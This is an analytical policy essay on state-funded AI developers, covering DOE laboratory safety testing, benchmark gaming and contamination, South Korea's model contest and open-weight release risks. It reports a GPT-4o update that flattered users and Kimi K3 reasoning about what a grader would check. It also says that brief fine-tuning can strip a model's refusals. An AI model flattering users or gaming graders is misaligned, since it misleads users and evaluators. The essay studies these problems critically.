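Genesis-Science-1 would not do much to make the national laboratories frontier AI developers. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said the company was trying to catch up with GLM Flash, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai. In October, GLM-5.3 Flash was 11 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. If Arcee caught up with it, American scientists would have a very useful open model, but not one at the frontier, and Arcee would have done most of the development.

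The laboratories have a stronger claim to lead in specialised models. Some of these are surrogates, which learn from thousands of detailed simulations to predict the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. A surrogate for a fusion reactor can be the best of its kind without general language ability. Its predictions are also easier to check than a chatbot's answers, because researchers can run the full simulation and compare the results.

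The laboratories get some benefit from market discipline when they adapt commercial models, because paying businesses have usually complained about a frontier model's common faults before it reaches a DOE scientist. But further training can weaken a model's refusals, as may have happened with humain-m3, so the laboratories have to retest each version they tune.

Relying on companies also complicates the laboratories' role as evaluators. Companies have committed about five times as much to Genesis as the Senate draft would provide, mostly in goods and services that they control. A laboratory that publishes an embarrassing test result could be criticising a supplier that its scientists depend on. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a different conflict, since it competes with the companies it tests. DOE could reduce its laboratories' conflict by paying evaluators from a separate budget and letting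 them publish without approval from the staff who negotiate with suppliers.

### What the laboratories can offer safety testing

Some tests of AI need knowledge that a company cannot legally obtain by itself. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need to know which details of weapon design are correct and secret. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia employ people with that knowledge and the security clearances to use it. These laboratories work under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

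In 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic found a way to share some of this expertise without the government having to reveal weapon designs or Anthropic having to hand over its users' conversations. Government specialists tested Claude, then drew up a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, in a form that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests.

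That figure can be misleading because almost all conversations about nuclear physics are innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong accusations than right ones. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier correctly identifies 96% of dangerous conversations and 96% of innocent ones. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 96 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 40,000 others. A real system can set a stricter threshold or check flagged conversations a second time, but someone still has to decide how many innocent users it may inconvenience.

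The laboratories also have biological expertise. In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether a model with vision and voice capabilities would help people carry out laboratory tasks such as growing cells. A written exam can measure a model's knowledge of biology, but not whether its advice would help a beginner in the laboratory. A study with real people and harmless materials comes closer to measuring how dangerous that advice could be.

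Secure computers let the laboratories' scientists test AI models in conditions that a commercial lab cannot reproduce. In 2025 OpenAI's models were installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that later moved to a classified network. Scientists there can ask questions that would reveal secrets if typed into an ordinary chatbot. But they often cannot publish their findings, so other researchers cannot check the work and the public has to trust a summary.

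The laboratories have also long analysed hazards before starting work. Under DOE's safety system, staff define the job, identify what could go wrong, choose controls, do the work within those controls and then use what they learned to improve the controls. The operator of a nuclear facility must write a detailed safety analysis and get DOE's approval before operating. An equivalent for an AI agent would list the tools it could use, the worst damage it could do with each one and the control that would prevent that damage. The agent would not get any tool for which nobody could identify a reliable control.

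This method works best when engineers understand how a system fails, and they understand how a pump breaks much better than why a language model deceives someone. Experience with nuclear weapons may be more relevant. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so Los Alamos and Livermore use simulations, experiments on components and reviews of each other's work to judge whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. AI developers also have to judge the risk of disasters that they cannot safely stage, and two competing teams with full access to the same model might find faults that its developer missed.

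This expertise gives DOE the means to test models unusually well, but it doesn't by itself make the laboratories careful, and some of their nuclear sites have poor safety records. To use the expertise on Genesis-Science-1, DOE would have to give the laboratories time to test the finished weights for nuclear and biological dangers, and the power to delay Arcee's release if they found any.

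## Benchmark rankings as a replacement for customer feedback

A commercial lab hears about its model's faults from customers without asking. It can see how much people use the model, which answers they ask it to redo and which tasks they abandon. Business customers complain when an agent breaks something hours into a task, and some cancel. A state developer that gives its model away learns much less, especially if people run the model on their own computers. For the ministry that funds the developer, the easiest substitute for this feedback is a benchmark ranking, which orders models by their scores on a fixed set of tests.

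### What customers notice and rankings miss

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they told it. The update had done well in the company's own tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Complaints spread within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. OpenAI thought customer feedback was partly to blame, because it had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had rated individual flattering answers highly, but they objected when every answer was flattering. So ratings can mislead a company too, but complaints and the fear of losing customers led OpenAI to correct the mistake quickly.

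Besides being fast, rankings are useful to a ministry because they are public, so officials do not have to trust the developer's private figures. They also put models from Abu Dhabi, Seoul and California on one scale, which sales figures cannot do for a model that nobody buys. But they do not show whether people keep using a model after trying it.

Gulf developers treat rankings as proof of national success. When MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched K2 Think, the university's chair, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, praised the "new global benchmark" it had set. In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), the institute's chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, presents Falcon-H1 Arabic's top score on an Arabic leaderboard as proof that TII can build sovereign AI. Hacid also describes the model as a response to users across the Arab world who had asked for better handling of dialects and long documents, which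 suggests that free models do bring in some feedback.

### How a weaker model can come first

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 50. Each test result varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the best of the ten results, it will report 53.1 on average.

| Equal versions tested | Average gain from publishing only the best |
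|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Suppose a rival's model is truly 2 points better, and the rival tests it once. The developer with ten versions will still get the higher score about two times in three. Its advantage disappears if someone tests the published version again, because luck does not carry over to the new test.

Retesting on the same questions does not help with contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They gave a Qwen2.5 maths model the first 60% of each problem in a popular maths test and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It could not do this for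 any of the problems written after its release.

A developer can also choose which models to compare its own with. TII's announcement in January 2026 compared Falcon-H1 Arabic with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, both more than a year old by then. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for a compressed version of MBZUAI's largest model, describes it as competitive with closed frontier models. The closed models in its table are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. HUMAIN, which announced humain-m3 on the same day, compared its Arabic scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. MBZUAI's table does include many tests that K2 Horizon loses, including a physics test on which it scored 8.6% and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 20.9%.

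### Falcon on the 2023 leaderboard

Falcon 40B ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard soon after its release in May 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran the leaderboard and averaged scores from four tests. Falcon's lead over Meta's LLaMA 65B puzzled researchers because Meta had published a much higher score for LLaMA on one of the tests, the MMLU knowledge test, than the leaderboard showed. Hugging Face found that which model scored higher depended on the program used to run the test.

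| Program running MMLU | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard's | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| The test authors' | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford University's | 63.7% | 57.1% |

The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer, whereas the test's original program compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. TII had done nothing wrong, but its first place depended heavily on the leaderboard's method. After Hugging Face changed that method, LLaMA moved ahead.

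Falcon 180B also started at the top of the openly released base models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 68.74 points in September 2023. TII had trained it with about four times as much computing power as Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Two months later Hugging Face added new tests, and the two models were almost level, at 67.85 for Falcon and 67.87 for Llama.

Users had reasons to prefer Llama that did not affect the score. Falcon 180B needed eight data-centre chips to run even in compressed form, and it could take in only half as much text at once as Llama. By May 2025 TII had counted about 55 million downloads of all its Falcon models, while Meta had counted 1 billion of its Llama models two months earlier. Both totals are rough because they include repeated and automatic downloads, but the gap is very wide for models that had once been level on the leaderboard. TII later switched to smaller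 models, as a company with dissatisfied customers might also have done.

### K2 Think and the ETH Zurich re-evaluation

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presented MBZUAI's 32-billion-parameter model as the best open-source system for difficult maths. The launch announcement said that it also outperformed flagship models 20 times larger. The main evidence was an average over four sets of competition problems. Three had 30 questions each and the fourth, Omni-MATH-HARD, had 173. Because the average counted every question equally, Omni-MATH-HARD made up 66% of its weight.

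The figures below come from the paper, except the last column, which weights the four tests equally, and the 63.6 in the second row, which is derived from the paper's other results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | Average by question | Average by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think, model alone | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
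| Nemotron 32B | 87.1 | 82.7 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.9 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 53.2 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

K2 Think beat DeepSeek V3.1, a model about 20 times larger, on only one of the four tests. When the tests count equally, K2 Think falls behind both DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

The full system also used a separate model to write a plan for each problem and another to choose which of K2 Think's three answers to submit. The other models in the table got one attempt and no plan. Without these additions, K2 Think did worse than Nemotron, a model of the same size from the American chip company Nvidia.

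Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich published a re-evaluation titled *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that K2 Think's training data included at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD problems and about 22% of the problems in one of the coding tests used to evaluate it. They also objected to the extra attempts, the weighting, and the weak settings used for some rivals, such as running GPT-OSS at medium instead of high effort. In their own tests on maths competitions, K2 Think did not match even GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model.

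The contamination is the most serious of these faults, because it affected the one test that carried most of the weight and on which K2 Think beat DeepSeek. K2 Think may also have benefited from starting from Qwen2.5, a model that Wu and colleagues found had memorised other maths problems. The paper's text also carelessly reports that K2 Think beat GPT-OSS 20B on a coding test by 64.0 to 42.2, although the paper's own table gives GPT-OSS 20B a score of 73.2.

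The ETH researchers could find the contamination because MBZUAI had used public training data and disclosed which data it used. They could not have searched a closed commercial model's training data in the same way. Open state developers will therefore get caught more often than closed companies, even if both contaminate their tests equally often.

MBZUAI does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but the next version of K2 Think addressed several of the complaints. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the team removed test problems from the training data, replaced Qwen with a model of its own and had Artificial Analysis evaluate the result. Outside criticism did improve the work, but the changes took four and a half months, and a developer can correct a claim much faster than it can train a new model.

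The Artificial Analysis results were also more useful than a maths ranking because they showed how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know, which would have mattered more to a paying customer than competition maths. It did this on 52% of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 89% for the model it was built on.

### South Korea's elimination contest

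South Korea's science ministry runs a national AI programme based on evaluation. In 2025 it chose five company-led teams to develop Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. SemiAnalysis puts the government's total budget at about $350 million and describes a plan to cut the field to four teams, then three, then two, in rounds of roughly six months. The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game in bid to compete with US, China* (2026) reports that people nicknamed the programme after the television drama about a deadly elimination contest. The companies have other businesses, so elimination ends their state support but does not close them.

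The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of the expected one. The judges cut NC AI, which belongs to a games company, because of its model's performance, and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, because they did not consider its model Korean enough. Naver had used trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen for its encoder, the component that turns images or sound into something a language model can process. LG AI Research came first, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

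The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports the ministry's definition of an independent model. A team may use open-source tools, but it has to train the whole model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and training process. No foreign licence may limit Korea's control of the result. Humain-m3, the first K2 Think and Shanghai's Intern-S1 would all have failed this test, since each started from another developer's model.

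The rule is hard to apply because nearly every developer borrows something. The head of a Korean start-up accused one of the teams, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage responded with a public verification, and the accuser apologised, Digital Today reports. SK Telecom's model also drew criticism.

Few customers would care where a model's image encoder came from, as long as the model read their invoices correctly. The ministry cares because a foreign supplier might change its terms. Naver could keep using its existing copy of the encoder if that happened, so the rule seems to be more about learning to build every part domestically than about any immediate danger. That is a legitimate use of public money, but it can reward a worse product.

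After the first round, the ministry opened one extra place and let the eliminated companies apply. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, this weakened the threat of elimination just as it had become believable. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined, as did Kakao, another large internet company. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) explains that many in the industry thought the risks of a second attempt outweighed the benefits. The place went to Motif.

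In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, even though its model scored high on the Artificial Analysis index. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) gives the weights as 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. With those weights, a team that leads a rival by 10% of the available benchmark points loses its overall lead if it trails by 7% of the remaining points. Because the ministry also counted experts' and users' opinions, the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described is smaller here than in a contest based on benchmark scores alone.

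But expert opinion is harder for outsiders to check than a ranking anyone can reproduce, and so harder for the ministry to defend. Motif objected to its elimination, and the ministry promised a final decision within 15 days, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). Fairness had been in dispute since January, when critics complained that the ministry had changed the rules to admit the extra team.

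The contest also compares Korean teams mainly with one another, whereas customers compare them with the global leaders every time they choose a model. Money Today (2026) reports that on the day the ministry announced the August results, it was considering a major restructuring of the project because Korean models were so far behind those leaders. By then, the ministry had spent a year choosing among domestic models.

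### Commercial labs play the same game

Commercial labs work hard to improve their rankings even though they have customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines about 2 million contests on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The contests covered 243 models from 42 developers. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. A developer could publish only the score of the version it liked best.

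Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the site, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also found that increasing the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

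*The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors who work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper's account in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error, and that an AI judge, not people, had scored the related test. It calculated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new visitors voted.

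New votes remove luck, as LMArena says, but not the advantage of choosing the version that suits the site's visitors. LMArena counts that advantage as a real improvement, which it is only if visitors want the same things as people who use the model for work. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model does in long tasks with consequences. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison says LMArena's first response skipped the most interesting point, that unpublished scores encourage companies to game the rankings.

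Llama 4 shows how much the choice of version can affect a ranking. Meta entered an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, and it took second place. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Developers were disappointed with Llama 4, and Meta reorganised its AI work within months. Although this is the best-known commercial example, Meta gave Llama away and paid for it from advertising, so it was closer to TII than to Anthropic in not needing the model's users to pay.

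Paying customers do not prevent the problem either. Moonshot depends heavily on them, but LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that its Kimi K3 model kept reasoning about what a grader would check, even when the prompt mentioned no grader. K3 also did worse on the company's biology tests than its coding scores suggested. Alibaba sells access to its models too, and Qwen2.5 had still memorised test problems. (Some of the researchers who showed this work at the state-funded Shanghai AI Laboratory.)

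So commercial labs have done the same things state developers did in these cases, and Meta did them on a larger scale. But more depends on the ranking when a state funds the developer. If a company's model disappoints after a good ranking, its customers can stop paying within weeks. A ministry that has only the ranking may keep believing it until an outsider repeats the test, as the ETH researchers did.

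### Tests that come closer to customer feedback

The simplest improvement is to use hidden or newly written questions. A developer cannot train on a problem that does not exist yet, which is why the ETH researchers used recent competitions. But new questions only fix contamination, so a model can excel at unseen competition maths and still lose track of a customer's instructions halfway through a job.

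Tests based on real work come closer to customer feedback. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI built in 2025, uses more than 1,400 freelance software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. Artificial Analysis tests models on professional tasks, such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets, and compares their work in pairs. K2 Horizon's download page lists its score as 1,441, against 1,498 for GLM 5.2 and 1,584 for Claude Sonnet 5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, K2 Horizon's work would win about 42% of comparisons with GLM and 30% with Claude. A minister could understand those figures as easily as a ranking, and they are more useful for deciding whether an office should use the model.

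Usage data comes closest to customer feedback. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models, publishes how much text each one processes, which shows which models people return to. The number of companies offering an open-weight model is another clue, because they need customers to cover their costs. In October, Artificial Analysis counted one company offering the largest K2 Horizon model. MBZUAI had named four partners for the whole family at its launch. Usage can also mislead, since people may choose a model because it is free or because their government tells them to.

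State programmes use some of these methods. South Korea bases a quarter of its scoring on user evaluations, MBZUAI publishes outside evaluations, and laboratory scientists are designing the tests for Genesis-Science-1. None seems to tie funding to whether people keep using the model when they are free to choose another. A ministry could measure this cheaply by giving public agencies a budget to spend on any approved model and checking after a year how many still use the national one.

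## Open-weight release as a state strategy

TII, MBZUAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory give most of their models away. A company would lose sales by doing this, but a government may gain soft power, the ability to win cooperation through attraction instead of threats or payment. So far, governments have mostly hoped for this influence rather than gained it. The main drawback is that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

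### How a free model could win influence

Developers built Sunflower, a language model from Uganda, on Alibaba's Qwen3. 国际在线's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), a Chinese state-media summary of a New York Times report, describes a coffee farmer who uses Sunflower to talk with others about crops and farm management.

A government could gain from such a project in five steps:

1. Developers abroad download the model because it is free and they need nobody's permission.
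2. They adapt it to their own language or industry.
3. They come to depend on the software and technical standards that go with it. Switching to another model would mean repeating much of the training and testing.
4. The country that released the model gains a reputation for being capable and generous.
5. Some users buy that country's chips or cloud computing, because the model runs well on them.

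Chinese companies give African developers free computing and engineering advice, according to 国际在线. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD have a similar strategy. Each published more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, many tuned for the company's own chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

The later steps are much less certain than the first two. Sunflower's developers can run it on American chips without ever buying anything from China. Suppose 1,000 organisations download a model, 100 adapt it, 20 come to depend on it and five buy cloud services from its developer. If training cost $14 million, as it may have for Falcon 180B, a company would need an average profit of $2.8 million per customer to break even. A ministry can count all 1,000 downloads as a success and fund the next model even if it doesn't recover the training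 cost.

A sponsor that needs no licence revenue can also release more of each model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none disclosed its training data in the detail that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Companies have good reason to hide their data from competitors, and they gain little from supporting a language with few paying speakers.

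Companies with other sources of income can also afford to give models away. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg explaining that Meta gave Llama away because more users would help to improve it. But Meta eventually has to show shareholders some benefit, while TII has to satisfy only Abu Dhabi's government.

### Falcon's licences and foundation

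When TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, it asked companies for a royalty of 10% on any revenue above $1 million a year that they earned from the model. By the end of the month it had dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A start-up that was counting on royalties would have found it harder to give them up.

The licence for Falcon 180B was stricter. Companies could use the model commercially for free, but they needed TII's permission to sell access to it as a hosted service. They also had to follow an acceptable-use policy, which TII could change later. Such a policy gives TII legal recourse against misuse, but only if TII finds out about it and can take the user to court.

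In February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) launched the non-profit Falcon Foundation and committed $300 million to it (TII, 2024). That would pay for about 21 training runs at the cost of Falcon 180B's. The foundation was to adapt Falcon models to particular industries, provide computing power for further research and give outside contributors a say in decisions, with professors and industry figures as its ambassadors. The announcement set no deadline for spending the money and no measure of success, so it is hard to tell whether the foundation has done what TII wanted.

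### Chinese policy and Chinese companies' own reasons

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source technology for more than a decade. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find three aims in its policy documents: attracting developers to shared tools, influencing technical standards and reducing dependence on foreign technology. The five-year plan that began in 2021 made open source part of the national digital strategy, and a 2025 policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem".

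In 2026 the policy became more prominent in Chinese diplomacy. Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July, where he pledged support for open-source models and promised to provide AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In September Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies (CKGSB Knowledge, *China’s AI push to the Global South*).

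The companies that make the models have commercial reasons to release them. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba expanded Qwen into a large family of models that developers reuse as components in many products. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a popular model it gives away. A younger company such as Moonshot can use free models to reach foreign developers who might hesitate to send their data to China.

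American chip controls probably strengthened these incentives. Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project to change it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks of China-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. This is consistent with developers turning to technology that a foreign government could not withhold. It doesn't prove that the controls caused the rise, since popular new models may have come out at the same time.

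So Beijing appears to be encouraging open releases that many companies wanted to make anyway. Lim and Wen also say that the openness of Chinese models fits Xi's message but is not necessarily part of a geopolitical plan. The state's interests and the companies' could still conflict. For example, Moonshot could lose overseas business if Beijing imposed the limits on foreign access that it was considering in July.

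### American encouragement without a national model

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration described open models as geostrategically valuable and wanted American ones to become global standards, but it left the decision to release a model to the developer. It also directed the government to evaluate the security risks of Chinese frontier models. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three such assessments, two of them apparently of models that had already been in use for some time. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) criticises the delays. The Department of Energy has since begun supporting open models for science, including Genesis-Science-1.

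In July 2026 Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the three companies and others published a letter arguing that "premature restrictions" could weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. OpenAI and Anthropic separately raised concerns about Chinese models with policymakers. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models for customers.

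*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the US government combined bans on government purchases with support for American alternatives, rather than banning Chinese open-weight models outright. That support has limits, since the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

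American open-weight models were also exempt from the voluntary safety review that the White House presented to companies in August. According to 王, the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, though an open model with breakthrough capabilities might have to go through it later. The exemption is understandable while open models are less capable, but testing before release matters more for open models because their developers cannot withdraw them.

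### What the adoption figures measure

Chinese open models are ahead on most measures of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. By the end of that period, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives, or adapted versions, were based on Chinese models.

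Qwen alone accounted for 82% of the Chinese downloads. Its developer, Alibaba, is a private company, so while the figures are good evidence that free models can spread, they are poor evidence that state developers know how to achieve this. TII, which is state-funded, had counted only about 55 million Falcon downloads by May 2025.

The totals vary widely even for Qwen. The table combines Lambert and Brand's count with figures from Darth Sahara's *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026), Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026) and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

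| Who counted | When | Qwen downloads | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | March 2026 | 942 million | No total |
| Hugging Face, for 2026 only | August 2026 | 2.045 billion | No total |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | More than 3 billion | More than 300,000 |
| Alibaba | November 2026 | More than 4 billion | More than 330,000 |
| Hugging Face | 30 November 2026 | No total | More than 170,000 |

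Some of the gap comes from different counting rules. Lambert and Brand leave out models that don't generate text, and Alibaba may include downloads from other websites. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. An automated test that downloads the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank can serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once.

Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. The Chinese lead in downloads is therefore mostly a lead in small models. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with the norm for models of the same size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the normal figure, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well below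 it.

Chinese models also lead on measures of actual use, though each measure covers only part of the market. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of August 2026, compared with 9.17 trillion for American models. OpenRouter's figures exclude usage by the many businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

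*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that 44% of research papers from 2026 that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. Chinese families made up 60.5% of those choices, or about 27% of all single-family papers. US patents, however, almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models more than they admit in legal documents.

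The evidence from developing countries consists mostly of interviews and examples. Developers in Kenya, Uganda and elsewhere told the New York Times that they cared more about cost, control of their data and whether a model would run on modest hardware than about where it came from. 国际在线 presents this as a success for China. Their answers could equally mean that they would switch to an Indian or American model if it were cheaper.

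### Adoption has not yet brought clear political influence

Remler argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology, even if nobody in Beijing does anything. Chinese rules require public AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", so a student in Nairobi who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan could get the party's view. This is plausible, but download figures don't measure whether users believe what they read. There seems to be no evidence yet that a government has changed a vote, a trade decision or a technical standard because developers in its country use Chinese models.

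South Korea is a counterexample, because dependence on Chinese models seems to have made its science ministry more anxious to do without them. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3% of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 started from Chinese ones, up from 1.2% in 2023. In January, the ministry removed Naver Cloud from its national contest for using part of Qwen. Similarly, Saudi Arabia commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax while pursuing large American partnerships.

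Open weights also give the releasing country little power to punish the countries that use them. If Uganda quarrelled with China, Sunflower would keep working. Beijing could stop the free computing or withhold the next Qwen model, but neither would hurt as quickly as the American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to keep lawful copies of open models and the computers to run them, because the United States might one day restrict which Chinese models its allies can use. Following this advice would also make them harder for Beijing to pressure. Open release is therefore more likely to bring a country goodwill and some influence over technical standards than the power to coerce.

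### What the developer cannot undo

Open weights cannot be recalled once downloaded, which would protect Uganda from Beijing but also prevents the developer from taking the model away from a criminal. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model from its site, which stops many casual users but not people who already have copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so products built on the old version keep its flaws. The developer also cannot see what people ask the model, so it cannot notice when someone is using it to plan an attack.

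Users can remove the safeguards as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. An attacker does not have to collect the examples, because the model will write them if prompted in the right way. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

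Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Models trained on filtered data resist tampering much more strongly and do just as well on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, since a user can give the model a document containing the missing information. Developers that publish their training data, as MBZUAI does, at least let outsiders check what they filtered.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

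Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the partly state-owned company formerly known as Zhipu. The framework covers only open models near the frontier and begins with four groups of benefits.

Open-weight release helps oversight because outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and testers can attack a model with the same tools that criminals would use. It also helps research, because explaining how a model works internally often requires its weights, and teams with little money can build on existing models. Open weights widen adoption too. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records elsewhere, a security team can adapt one to defend its own network, and speakers of neglected languages can make versions that no company would sell them. Finally, open release spreads power more widely,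 since more companies and poorer countries can take part in building and governing AI.

These benefits are substantial, and some of them reduce risk. Their size depends on what the developer releases, since no one can repeat the training with the weights but not the training data. Tse and colleagues argue that the benefits justify taking openness seriously but do not settle whether a developer should release a particular model. They recommend making that decision by judging four dimensions together.

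| Dimension | What it covers | How open release changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what rules people use the model | Anyone can use it anywhere, without the developer's monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible | The developer must consider what an attacker could train it to do |
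| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too, and can adapt it |

A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula, but a hypothetical example supports their case for stricter limits by showing how a capability that is acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and its advice would let 10% of those who receive it succeed. If the developer hosts the model and blocks 90% of the attempts, ten people succeed. If it releases the weights and the attackers remove the safeguards, 100 succeed. To keep the number at ten, the open model's advice would have to work for only 1% of them.

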